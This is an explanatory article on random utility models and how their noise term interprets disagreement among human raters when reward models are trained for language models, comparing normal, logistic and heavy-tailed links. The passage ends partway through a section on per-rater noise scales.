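# What the noise term in random utility models says about disagreement among raters

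## What is a random utility model, and what is its noise term?

A random utility model describes choice mathematically. Each option has a utility, a number for how good the option is to the chooser, and a random amount raises or lowers that number at the moment of choice. The chooser takes the option with the highest total. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1920s to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. Economists adopted it around 1960 to study decisions such as which occupation to enter or where to live. Much of the training of language models, the systems behind chatbots, now also relies on it. Developers ask people which of two answers is better and use a random utility model to turn those choices into a score.

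The people who make these comparisons, called raters, often disagree. The model accounts for their disagreement through its random part, the noise term, which covers whatever the utility doesn't explain. This definition is loose enough to fit several quite different situations. A rater's answers may change from day to day, raters may have opposing tastes, or the question may have no clear answer.

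### Where comparisons enter the training of a language model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

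Comparisons are popular because they are easy to make. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have one correct response. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second, longer reply, and the reward model trains only on that preference.

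The reward is a hidden utility that the developers infer from raters' choices, since no rater supplies the score directly. The reward model then stands in for the raters. If the developers misunderstand what a split vote meant, their mistake affects the score and, through it, the language model's behaviour.

### From utilities to choice probabilities

Suppose that 100 raters compare answers A and B to the same question, and 60 of them choose A. Let u_A and u_B be the utilities of the two answers, and e_A and e_B the noise that happens to attach to each in a given judgment. The totals are

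U_A = u_A + e_A and U_B = u_B + e_B.

The rater picks A when U_A is larger than U_B. Collecting the noise on one side turns this condition into

e_B − e_A < u_A − u_B.

On the right is the utility gap, which is fixed. On the left is the difference between two random draws. Let F(x) be the probability that this difference falls below x. Then

P(A over B) = F(u_A − u_B).

The curve F, called the link function, converts a utility gap into the probability of choosing A. When the noise favours neither option, F(0) is one half. The probability rises towards 1 as the gap in favour of A grows, and falls towards 0 as the gap against A grows.

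The derivation assumes that the noise does not depend on the utilities. *Dissecting the random component of utility* (Louviere et al., 2002) reviews much empirical work and concludes that the noise and the utilities are unlikely to be independent, and that the variance of the noise is unlikely to be constant, either between people or within one person.

The shape of F depends on the distribution of the noise. Normally distributed noise gives the Thurstone (probit) model. The Bradley-Terry (logistic) model, standard in reward model training, uses the curve σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). According to McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), this curve results when the noise for each option is drawn independently from a distribution that he calls Weibull and most textbooks now call Gumbel. In the example, F must equal 0.6, which the logistic curve reaches at a gap of log(60/40), or about 0.41.

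A reward model arrives at such a gap by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the recorded choices. For a single comparison the Bradley-Terry loss is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

where the two r's are the scores of the chosen and the rejected answer. The loss is small when the chosen answer already scores far higher. It is large for an upset label, a recorded choice that goes against the sign of the model's utility gap. Minimising the average loss is the same as making the observed choices as probable as possible under the model.

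With 60 labels for A and 40 for B, and d for the gap between their scores, the total loss is

−60 log σ(d) − 40 log σ(−d).

The loss is smallest where 60(1 − σ(d)) = 40σ(d), so σ(d) = 0.6 and the gap is again 0.41. The fitted gap thus matches the pooled win rate, the share of all collected judgments that favour A. The gap is finite because 40 raters chose B. If all 100 had chosen A, the loss would keep falling as d grew, and no finite gap would minimise it.

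### What the choices leave undetermined

Adding the same constant to both utilities has no observable effect, because the constant cancels in the difference between them. Multiplying the utilities and the noise by the same positive factor k also has no observable effect, because k(u_A + e_A) exceeds k(u_B + e_B) exactly when u_A + e_A exceeds u_B + e_B. Batley (2007) calls these redundant degrees of freedom in *On ordinal utility, cardinal utility, and random utility*.

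Choices therefore reveal utility gaps only relative to the noise scale, the spread of the noise. With s for that scale, and F now standing for the curve at a scale of 1, the formula becomes

P(A over B) = F((u_A − u_B)/s).

Under the logistic curve, a gap of 1 with a noise scale s of 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing A, and so does a gap of 10 with a noise scale of 10. The Bradley-Terry loss omits s, which is equivalent to setting it to 1 and expressing every reward in units of noise. A gap of 0.41 may therefore come from raters who see a slight difference and judge carefully, or from raters who see a large difference and judge carelessly.

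Some researchers relax this by giving each rater a separate factor, β, that multiplies the utility gap. Liu and colleagues say that a rater with a high β makes choices that closely follow the underlying reward, so β works as the inverse of a personal noise scale. If raters share the same utilities, their choices can then show which raters are noisier, though the overall unit of utility remains arbitrary.

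The noise also gives the size of a reward its meaning. In the classical economic theory of choice, utility is ordinal, meaning that it only ranks the options and any relabelling that keeps the ranking is equally good. A perfectly consistent rater who always chose A over B would reveal only that A ranks higher. Batley shows that once noise is added to fixed utilities, the choice probabilities stay the same only if the utilities are shifted or rescaled by a positive factor, so differences in utility matter. A claim about how much better A is than B therefore depends partly on the noise.

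### Thurstone's law and its five cases

The model goes back to *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. He started from the fact that a person who compares the same two specimens several times does not always give the same answer. He supposed that each specimen sets off a reaction in the observer, which he called the discriminal process, and he left open whether it was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical. The reaction varies from one occasion to the next. Its most common value is the specimen's place on the scale, which corresponds to the utility, and its standard deviation is the discriminal dispersion. The observer prefers whichever specimen sets off the higher reaction on that occasion.

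For specimens with scale values S₁ and S₂ and dispersions σ₁ and σ₂, the law is

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

Here r is the correlation between the two fluctuations within one judgment, and x₁₂ is the standard normal quantile for the proportion of judgments that favor specimen 1 (about 0.25 for a proportion of 60%). This is the formula for P(A over B) with a normal link, solved for the gap, and the square root is the noise scale.

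If r could differ for every pair, each new comparison would add another unknown and the equations could not be solved. Thurstone therefore set out five cases, each adding to the assumptions of the one before.

| Case | Whose judgments | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| I | One observer, judging each pair many times | r is the same for all pairs |
| II | Many observers, each judging each pair once | Perceived values follow a normal distribution across the group |
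| III | As in I or II | r is zero |
| IV | As in I or II | Dispersions differ only slightly |
| V | As in I or II | All dispersions are equal |

Case V reduces the law to S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 x₁₂, with the common dispersion as the unit. Standard reward models make much the same simplification by using one noise scale for every answer. Thurstone warned against adopting Case V without an experimental test. An example in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (Thurstone, 1927) shows why. Three handwriting specimens have dispersions that grow by 50% at each step, say 1, 1.5 and 2.25. The second specimen lies 1 unit above the first, and the third lies 1.5 units above the second. Judges prefer the better specimen 71% of the time in both pairs, although the second gap is 50% larger than the first.

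Cases III to V make the arithmetic easier, while Case II keeps the equation from Case I but changes what it measures. In Case I, the proportion is a share of occasions, and the dispersion is how much one person's impression varies between those occasions. In Case II, the proportion is a share of people, and the dispersion is the spread of impressions across the group. That spread may include both momentary wavering and lasting differences in taste, but each person answers only once per pair, so there are no repeated answers to separate the two.

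Thurstone's justification for the step concerns the shape of the distribution. For a single observer, he spaced the scale so that the impressions would be normally distributed, which made normality part of the definition. For a group, he granted that normality was an assumption. He thought it probably safe for lifted weights, less certain for handwriting or English composition, and acceptable in practice "if the group is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements of a specimen. He saw that two opposed camps could make the distribution non-normal, but he did not discuss a further problem, which is that the dispersion in Case II no longer measures any one person's inconsistency even when the distribution is normal. His summary still describes all these concepts as concerning the variation with which the same observer perceives a stimulus on different occasions.

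The same papers give the dispersion a third meaning, the ambiguity of the specimen being judged. Thurstone assigns each specimen a dispersion and says that an ambiguous specimen will have a large one. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences* he calls a specimen more ambiguous when several hundred judges differ more widely about its excellence, which makes ambiguity and disagreement between people the same thing by definition. Within a single year, he had used one symbol for an observer's wavering, the spread of opinion in a group and the ambiguity of the thing judged.

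Thurstone's language about error also varied. In *Psychophysical Analysis* (1927), he speaks of correct and incorrect judgments, which makes sense for weights or lights. He suggests that practice narrows an observer's dispersion, so the observer tells two lights apart more often even though they look no brighter or dimmer than before. But for qualities without a physical measure, he drops the idea of correctness in *Three Psychophysical Laws* because there is no objective criterion, and the proportions are only "proportions of similar judgments". By that standard, an analyst has no basis in the example for calling the 40 votes for B mistakes.

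### How economists reinterpreted the randomness

McFadden credits the economist Jacob Marschak with bringing this work into economics in 1960, writing both alone and with H. D. Block. Batley shows that Marschak and Block still placed the randomness within the chooser. Their model described a single person whose ranking of the options could change each time the same choice came up. Marschak stated that his concepts referred to one given person unless he specified otherwise.

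According to Batley, McFadden recast the model as one of a population in work from 1968. Batley attributes the change to practical needs, since economists cared more about markets than about individuals and had data on the choices of many people.

McFadden justifies the change mathematically. A person who draws a new utility function for every choice and then maximises it is "formally equivalent" to an experimenter who draws people at random from a population with differing but fixed utility functions. Both descriptions yield the same choice probabilities. The population version also appealed to economists because everyone in it is rational, and choices look random only because the analyst does not know who will be drawn next. Thurstone made the same move from Case I to Case II, but McFadden states the equivalence openly and treats it as an advantage.

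Econometricians commonly associate the broader form of this view, in which the noise includes everything the analyst fails to observe, with Manski's *The structure of random utility models* (1977). On this view, the noise depends on what the analyst knows as well as on the choosers, so recording more about the raters or the answers could reduce it without anyone changing their mind.

The equivalence holds for the probabilities, but it does not imply that all noise comes from differences between people. McFadden also discusses a model with two random parts, tastes that vary across the population and a leftover disturbance. When people choose between a bicycle and a pony, their tastes for machines or animals largely determine the choice. When they choose between two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim, those tastes largely cancel and the leftover disturbance has more influence. The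 mix of taste differences and leftover disturbance in the noise can therefore depend on the pair. The same is presumably true of answers from a language model, with lasting tastes mattering more in a choice between a blunt reply and a warm one than in a choice between two near-paraphrases. Louviere and colleagues likewise treat differences between people as only one component of the variability that analysts do not observe.

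### Three readings of 60 out of 100

The 60 votes for A and 40 for B are compatible with at least three different groups of raters.

If the disagreement comes from inconsistency, each of the 100 raters chooses A with probability 0.6. They all have the same utilities and the same noise distribution, so those who chose B would more likely than not choose A if asked again. The expected number of A choices is 60, but another round might give 55 or 65.

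Under heterogeneity, 60 raters firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, and each would give the same answer every time. The only randomness is in which rater the analyst picks.

Under ambiguity, 20 raters prefer A and the other 80 have no view, perhaps because the answers are equally good or the request was too vague to say which is better. The 80 pick at random and about 40 of them choose A, so A again gets about 60 votes in total.

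A Bradley-Terry fit returns a gap of 0.41 in each case. If the raters are inconsistent, each rater has this gap, measured relative to their own noise. If they form two camps, the gap doesn't describe any individual rater. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the camps' sizes, and it would stay the same if the minority felt ten times as strongly. If most raters have no view, the gap combines the preference of 20 people with the random choices of the other 80. Actual groups of raters may well contain some of each, but the standard reward model assumes the first case by default. Liu and colleagues point out that it implicitly assumes all annotators share the same preference mechanism, so the probability of choosing A is 0.6 no matter who is asked.

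## Does it matter whether the noise is normal, logistic or heavier-tailed?

The shape of the noise makes little difference when a vote is as close as 60 to 40. If one unit of utility is the gap at which raters choose the better answer 75% of the time, a 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.38 with normal noise, 0.37 with logistic noise, and 0.32 with Cauchy noise, which produces extreme values far more often than the other two. The shape matters much more when the vote is lopsided, because it then determines how large a gap a near-unanimous vote implies and how far one dissenting vote should move a reward model's scores.

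### How each kind of noise gives its link

The link function is the cumulative distribution of the difference between two noise draws, so an assumption about the noise fixes the curve.

Normal noise gives the Thurstone (probit) model. In Case V, where the noise on every answer is independent and has the same standard deviation τ, the difference has standard deviation τ√2, so

P(A over B) = Φ((u_A − u_B)/(τ√2)),

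where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable.

The logistic curve comes from Gumbel noise, for which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−e^(−x)). The distribution is lopsided, with a longer tail of high values than of low ones. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a proof that amounts to turning the choice into a race. Each Gumbel draw equals −log T, where T is a random waiting time from the exponential distribution. Write v for e^u. Answer A wins when u_A − log T_A exceeds u_B − log T_B, which happens exactly when T_A/v_A is smaller than T_B/v_B. The two ratios behave like the ringing times of two alarm clocks that go off at random, with average rates v_A and v_B. The probability that A's clock rings first is its share of the combined rate, so

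P(A over B) = v_A/(v_A + v_B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B))).

Cauchy noise has a density proportional to 1/(1 + x²), which falls so slowly that the distribution has no variance. The difference between two independent Cauchy draws is again Cauchy, and its scale is the sum of the two scales. With s for that sum, the link is an arctangent:

P(A over B) = 1/2 + (1/π) arctan((u_A − u_B)/s).

The Student-t family has density proportional to (1 + x²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2), where the degrees of freedom ν control how heavy the tails are. It is the Cauchy at ν = 1 and approaches the normal as ν grows. Statisticians usually assign this distribution directly to the difference in noise and call the result the robit link. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use it in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression*, a paper on learning from unreliable machines.

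The curves are similar near the centre but differ in the tails. As the utility gap d grows, the probability that a rater chooses the lower-utility item falls roughly like e^(−d²/2) under the probit, like e^(−d) under the logistic and like 1/d under the Cauchy, with d in each curve's own units.

### What the tails change

Each link in the table is scaled to give a 75% win rate at a gap of 1. The Student-t row uses three degrees of freedom.

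| Link | Upsets at a gap of 5 | Gap implied by a 99% win rate | A over C, if A beats B and B beats C 75% of the time each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | 0.04% | 3.4 | 91% |
| Logistic | 0.4% | 4.2 | 90% |
| Student-t | 1.6% | 5.9 | 89% |
| Cauchy | 6.3% | 31.8 | 85% |

The probit and the logistic give very similar probabilities. According to *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling* (Andrich, 1978), a suitable rescaling brings the two curves within 0.01 of each other at every gap. Yet at a gap of 5, upsets are about eleven times as common under the logistic. The difference is tiny in percentage points, but the usual loss is a logarithm of the probability, so it depends on the ratio.

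The Cauchy differs clearly from both the normal and the logistic. Suppose raters split 75 to 25 on one pair of answers and 99 to 1 on another. The second utility gap is about four times the first under the logistic and 32 times the first under the Cauchy. A developer who uses rewards to measure how much better one answer is would draw quite different conclusions from the same votes, depending on which distribution the model assumes.

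The last column can be used to test the link. Utility gaps add up, so if A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, then A is 2 above C whatever the noise. The links predict different win rates at a gap of 2, which can be tested by having raters compare A with C directly. Even if the other two win rates are known exactly, the difference between the logistic and Cauchy predictions reaches two standard errors only after about 200 judgments of A against C. Separating the logistic from the probit takes about 2,800.

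Real data are consistent with this arithmetic. Yellott describes a model that Dawkins proposed in 1969, in which the subject can choose an option only when a fluctuating level of excitation exceeds that option's threshold. For pairs, this is equivalent to a random utility model with another link, under which A would beat C 87.5% of the time. According to Yellott, the threshold model, the probit and the logistic all fitted Dawkins's large collection of pair-comparison data very well.

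Ordinary reward data rarely allow this test. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a typical dataset has only half as many comparisons as answers, because each answer appears in only one comparison. To check the link this way, a developer has to collect repeated judgments on connected sets of answers.

Some results would rule out every link in the table. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. Under any fixed, rising link, A must beat C at least 90% of the time, because the gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B. Economists call this strong transitivity. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes a robust class of choices in which it fails but a weaker condition holds. In this example, the weaker condition would require A to beat C only 60% of the time.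 Heavier tails would not fix the failure, because it comes from using one noise scale for all pairs when some pairs are easier to compare than others.

### Why Gumbel noise has a special place

Sun and colleagues attribute the use of the logistic link in rating game players to its better empirical fit and mathematical convenience. The link also has a theoretical justification in an axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959.

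Under Luce's choice axiom, the probability of choosing an option from a set equals the probability that the choice falls within a smaller set containing that option, times the probability of choosing the option from the smaller set. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) explains that this is equivalent to requiring that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. If raters favour A over B by 3 to 1 when they see only those two answers, the odds should still be 3 to 1 when they also see C. Gumbel noise satisfies the axiom because each answer has a weight v that doesn't depend on the other answers, and raters choose answers with probabilities proportional to these weights. The probability of choosing A from all three is v_A/(v_A + v_B + v_C).

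Pairwise data cannot show that the noise is Gumbel, because other distributions give the same link. For example, reversing the Gumbel distribution, so that the long tail consists of low values, leaves the distribution of the differences unchanged. Let v be 9 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. Under either version, A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% and A beats C 90%. The two versions differ only when a rater chooses among all three answers at once. A then wins 69% of the time with ordinary Gumbel noise and 73% with the reversed kind.

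Yellott proved that if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, only Gumbel noise is consistent with Luce's axiom once raters choose among three options as well as two. But he later constructed two other kinds of noise that give identical choice probabilities for up to three options, so such choices don't always identify the noise distribution. *A note on equivalent Thurstone models* extends this result to any number of options n, showing that some pair of noise distributions gives identical choice probabilities for sets of up to n options but different ones for n + 1.

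Yellott also derived the Gumbel distribution from a weaker requirement than Luce's. If a person choosing among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk is instead offered ten identical servings of each, and still takes only one, the probability of choosing coffee should presumably stay the same. Within this family of models, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. The highest of ten Gumbel draws has the original distribution shifted up by log 10, and the shift cancels because it is equal for all three drinks.

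The same example shows a weakness in the model. If only the coffee is duplicated, so the choice is between two identical cups of coffee and one equally good cup of tea, the model gives coffee a two-thirds chance because it draws fresh noise for each cup. The same problem arises when raters choose among several answers and two of them are near-copies.

All of these results assume that the noise on one option is independent of the noise on the others. Yellott concludes that without this assumption, the noise distribution cannot be identified from choices. A random amount that raises a rater's value for both answers equally, such as the effect of a generous mood, cancels in the comparison. Andrich makes the same point about lasting differences between people, so raters may differ greatly in generosity without this affecting their pairwise labels.

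The shape of the link also does not show where the noise comes from, which is consistent with the equivalence McFadden described. For example, Sun and colleagues derive the logistic link from annotators who each answer deterministically but have personal biases that follow a Gumbel distribution.

### How hard one dissenting label pulls

Suppose that a reward model has learned from other comparisons to score A above B by a gap of d, and a rater now chooses B. The loss on this upset label is −log F(−d). Its slope measures how strongly the label pushes training to reduce the gap:

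pull = f(d)/F(−d),

where f is the slope of the link curve. With the same scaling as before, the pull takes these values.

| Gap | Probit | Logistic | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 0.10 |

Under the probit, the pull keeps growing roughly in proportion to the gap, because the upset probability in the denominator shrinks faster than the slope in the numerator. For the standard logistic curve, the slope is σ(d)σ(−d), and dividing it by the upset probability σ(−d) gives a pull of σ(d), which never exceeds 1. The ceiling is 1.1 in the table because of the scaling. At large gaps, the Cauchy slope falls like 1/d² and the upset probability like 1/d, so the pull falls like 1/d. The pull for a Student-t link is about ν/d.

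A label that agrees with the model pulls the opposite way with force f(d)/F(d). An upset label's force is larger by a factor of F(d)/F(−d), the odds in favour of the expected choice. At a gap of 5, one upset label therefore balances about 2,700 agreeing labels under the probit, 243 under the logistic and 15 under the Cauchy.

The assumed noise distribution determines how much a lone dissenting vote changes the scores. If the noise is normal, a dissenting vote at a gap of 5 should occur about once in 2,700 judgments. Seeing one is strong evidence that the gap is too large, so training reduces the gap sharply. If the noise is Cauchy, the same vote should occur about once in 16 judgments, so it is unremarkable and the scores barely move. Logistic noise falls between the two. A dissenting vote changes the scores, but its effect is limited no matter how surprising the vote is.

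How strongly a dissenting vote should pull on the estimate depends on why the rater dissented. If the rater pressed the wrong button, the label holds no information about the answers, so a small pull is better. Wang and colleagues say that the robit is more robust than the probit or the logistic when some labels are flipped at random. But a heavy-tailed link discounts the vote just as much when the rater noticed a factual error that everyone else missed, or belongs to a minority with a firm preference.

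The pull of a conflicting label matters because a reward model uses the same parameters to score many answers. If 100 raters split 99 to 1 on a single pair and the model could score that pair independently of the others, every link would reproduce the split exactly, and the links would differ only in the score gap they assigned. In practice, the model's score for a pair comes largely from other pairs, and the link determines how much a label that conflicts with them can change the score.

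In *Robustness against outliers in ordinal response model via divergence approach*, Momozaki and Nakagawa (2022) study how far a single extreme observation can move the fitted coefficients in models that predict ordered categories from measured features. The effect is unbounded under the normal and logistic links. Under the heavier-tailed Student-t link, it levels off at a nonzero constant as the observation becomes more extreme. They prove that no choice of link makes the effect vanish under ordinary maximum likelihood.

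A label's pull on a coefficient equals its pull on the gap multiplied by the size of the feature. As an extreme feature grows, the gap grows in proportion. Under a heavy-tailed link, the pull on the gap shrinks at the same rate, so the product approaches a constant. When features stay within a fixed range, as they do in the theory of Sun and colleagues, the pull on the gap is the better guide.

### What a heavy-tailed link costs

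If the noise is logistic, a Cauchy link distorts the scale. True gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 5 produce win rates of 75%, 90%, 96% and 99.6%, which correspond to gaps of 1, 3.1, 8.9 and 78 under the Cauchy link. These gaps are not additive. If A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, A should be 2 above C, but the observed 90% win rate corresponds to a gap of 3.1. No set of scores can reproduce all three win rates, so the fitted scores can only approximate them.

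A second drawback appears when the reward model is wrong. Suppose it scores A above B by 5, although B is the better answer. Most labels for this pair will then count as upsets. At that gap, the Cauchy pull is less than a fifth of the logistic one, so correct labels take longer to fix the mistake. Because the pull weakens as the error grows, the loss is also not convex at large gaps, and training may settle on a solution that is not the best available. The probit and logistic losses avoid this second problem when the scores are a linear function of the features, because they are then convex.

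Developers can also limit the effect of outliers without assuming heavy-tailed noise. Momozaki and Nakagawa keep the normal or logistic link but change the loss, multiplying each label's influence by a power of the probability that the model gave it. A further term corrects for the bias this would otherwise introduce. Very surprising labels then have almost no influence, and their influence disappears faster under the normal link than under the logistic. In their experiments on artificial data and two real datasets, the new losses outperformed maximum likelihood both with and without outliers. Developers can instead keep an ordinary link and add a fixed probability of a random error.

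There is little direct evidence about which tail suits human judgments. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022) report in *POLAR* that a logistic link performed better than a normal one, and attribute this to its heavier tail. POLAR is a toolbox for tuning robots by asking a human operator which of two behaviours they prefer. The finding supports using a slightly heavier tail than the normal's, but it concerns individual operators' preferences, and labels pooled from many raters may behave differently.

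### Leaving the link unknown

A developer who trusts none of these curves can try to learn the link function from the data. Kallus (2025) proposes this in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* for methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

The method starts from a common training goal, which is to raise the average reward while limiting how far the language model drifts from a reference version. If the limit applies to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to

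π_ref(answer) · exp(r/β).

Here π_ref is the reference model's probability, r is the reward, and β depends on how tight the limit is. The log of the ratio of the new probability to the reference probability therefore equals r/β plus a constant for the question. The constant cancels between two answers to the same question, so the difference between their log ratios, which Kallus calls the index, is the utility gap divided by β.

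Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used training method, passes this index through the logistic curve. Kallus replaces that curve with an unknown rising function Ψ:

P(A over B) = Ψ(index).

We can usually learn both the index and the curve, because the additivity behind the A-B-C test limits how far one could stretch the index and bend the curve to compensate. The index for A against C must equal the index for A against B plus the index for B against C, and a stretched index must obey the same rule. With at least three possible answers and a rich enough variety of comparisons, the only stretching that does so is multiplication by a constant. The data then determine the rewards up to a scale and a shift, which is enough to find the best language model within a given KL limit.

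Kallus develops three versions of the method. PSPO alternates between sorting the comparisons by their current index to fit the best rising curve to the labels, and adjusting the language model with that curve held fixed. OSPO estimates the curve by averaging the labels of comparisons with similar indices, and is designed so that small errors in the curve have only a second-order effect on the language model. RSPO doesn't estimate the curve. It takes comparisons two at a time and trains the language model to give a higher index to a comparison the first answer won than to one the first answer lost. The practical version of RSPO uses a logistic loss for this ranking, so it still depends somewhat on the logistic form.

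The first experiment uses simulated preferences, so that the true rewards are known. Each run has 1,000 comparisons among ten possible actions, and Kallus repeats it 1,000 times. The labels come from a mixture of two shifted logistic curves,

P = ½σ(4(u − s)) + ½σ(4(u + s)),

where u is the true utility gap and s controls the departure from the logistic. At s = 0 the curve is exactly logistic, and a gap of 1 gives a 98% win rate. At s = 1.5, the highest value in the test, the same gap gives only 56%. The curve is almost flat around zero and climbs steeply further out.

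All the methods performed well at s = 0. As s grew, DPO and RSPO got worse, though RSPO offered some protection when s was small. PSPO achieved less reward overall but stayed roughly level, and OSPO performed best throughout.

The second experiment uses a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, but still has no human raters. The model produced two answers to each of 5,000 prompts. An existing reward model scored them, and Kallus generated labels by passing the score differences through the same family of curves. With logistic labels the methods gave similar results, and DPO again fell behind as the curve moved away from the logistic. RSPO was the most stable of the new methods, while OSPO and PSPO were noisier than in the simulation. Kallus ran only four repetitions and advises reading the results qualitatively. Both experiments show that a wrong link can do harm, but they don't measure how far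 human judgments depart from the logistic.

The mixture in these experiments can also describe two equally large groups that judge every pair, one leaning towards the first answer by s and the other towards the second by s. Their pooled votes follow exactly this curve. At s = 1.5 and an average gap of zero, one group chooses the first answer 99.8% of the time and the other 0.2% of the time, so the pooled win rate is 50% even though each group is almost perfectly consistent.

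A method with an unknown link absorbs all of this into Ψ. In the two-group case, it would recover the average utility gap but would not show that the groups exist. It would also need every pair to divide the groups by the same amount, because Kallus assumes that the noise has the same distribution for all questions and answers. If some pairs are divisive and others are not, a single curve cannot describe the votes, however flexible it is.

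### When only the order of rewards matters

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, because it is used to identify the better ones. On this view, any increasing function of the true reward works as well as the reward itself, and the Bradley-Terry model is one option among several. As an alternative, they train an ordinary classifier on the comparison labels. They compare the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, covering six base language models and two datasets, and conclude that the classifier is an effective and more flexible substitute.

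The argument works well for best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, because stretching the scores doesn't change which answer comes first. If raters have compared the relevant answers directly and often enough, the symmetric links will also all give the same order, since each assigns the higher score to whichever answer wins more than half the votes.

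Training a language model to maximise average reward depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards as well as their order. Suppose answer A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time. If the gap between A and B is set to 1, the gap between B and C is 4.2 under the logistic and 31.8 under the Cauchy. One language model always gives B, and another gives A 90% of the time and C 10% of the time. Relative to the first model, the second gains 0.9 × 1 from A and loses 0.1 × 4.2 from C under the logistic, or 0.1 × 31.8 under the Cauchy. Its average reward is therefore higher under the logistic and much lower under the Cauchy, although the answers rank A, B, C under both.

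Kallus drops the assumption of a common link, so the noise may vary from pair to pair, and assumes only that the better answer wins more than half the time. For flexible models, the labels then show which answer in each pair is better, but generally not by how much. Kallus notes that training on this information is still useful but may lead to a different language model from the one the true rewards would produce.

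The choice of link can change even the order of two answers that raters have not compared directly. Suppose A is four steps above C, where the higher answer at each step wins 75% of the time, and D beats C 99% of the time. Measured in these steps, A is 4 above C under every link, while D is 3.4 above C under the probit, 4.2 under the logistic and 31.8 under the Cauchy. The probit therefore ranks A above D, and the other two rank D above A. Most answers in reward data are compared with only one other answer, so a reward model has to rank most of them through indirect comparisons like these.

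## What follows if the noise is a rater's own inconsistency?

On this reading, there is a fact about which answer is better, and raters perceive it imperfectly. Each judgment measures the same utility gap with a new random error, and the 60 raters who chose A and the 40 who chose B disagree only because of these errors.

In *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, Webb and Picinali (2025) simulate listening tests on this assumption. Each sound has a true quality score between 0 and 5. For every comparison, the simulation draws a perceived score for each sound from a normal distribution around its true score and picks the sound with the higher one. It then reverses the result with a fixed probability, between 10% and 40%, to represent mistakes. Webb and Picinali count differences in listeners' preferences as a source of noise, so they treat a listener's real preference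 for the sound with the lower true score as a measurement error.

### Why more votes help

If the errors are independent, a majority vote tends to cancel them. When each rater is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time with 5 raters, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101. The expected number of correct votes grows in proportion to the number of raters, while its random variation grows only with the square root. Among 101 raters, about 61 should vote correctly, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the majority is wrong only when the count falls at least about two standard deviations below 61. Close pairs need far more votes. If each rater is right only 51% of the time, a majority of 101 is right 58% of the time.

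A reward model also uses the size of the majority. With n labels and a win rate p, the standard error of the fitted logistic gap is about 1/√(np(1 − p)). The gap of 0.41 from 100 labels therefore has a standard error of 0.20, which would fall to 0.02 with 10,000 labels. Liu and colleagues describe the same square-root rule for the parameters of a whole reward model, where accuracy also depends on how well the comparisons connect the answers.

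The practical advice is to collect redundant labels. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) describe this as a common solution to unreliable workers on crowdsourcing platforms, because the alternative is to test workers on tasks with known answers, and enough of these can be expensive to obtain.

### Why the noise carries strength of preference

Developers can learn how far apart two answers are in utility from how often a rater confuses them, whereas a perfectly consistent rater reveals only their order. Suppose a rater picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. Under the logistic link, the utility gaps are 0.41 and 2.2, so the second is more than five times the first.

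The same principle determines which comparisons are worth collecting. In the statistical theory that Liu and colleagues review, the information in a label is proportional to σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), where d is the gap, times a term for how much the two answers' features differ. σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) is 0.25 for a tie and 0.0066 at a gap of 5, so if the features are the same, it takes about 38 labels on a pair with that gap to provide as much information as one label on a tied pair. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, likewise find that only close calls identify the scale of the rewards in their model. A developer who deletes every comparison on which raters disagree therefore discards the labels that are most informative about the size of the gaps.

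Inferring how far apart two items are from how often raters confuse them requires assuming that pairs confused equally often are equally far apart. This assumption fails when some items produce more variable impressions than others, as with Thurstone's handwriting specimens. It could fail in the same way for answers from a language model. Suppose one pair of answers differs by a wrong date, which 90% of raters notice, and another pair consists of long legal explanations that differ just as much in usefulness, but only 60% of raters pick the better one. A random utility model would assign the first pair a gap of 2.2 and the second a gap of 0.41. A noise scale that varies by prompt would relax the assumption, but the refinements below mostly keep it and change the assumptions about the raters or the labels.

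### A noise scale for each rater

Raters may share a utility and still differ in how carefully they judge. The simplest refinement is the personal factor on the utility gap described earlier, written here as λ_i for rater i:

P(A over B) = σ(λ_i × gap).

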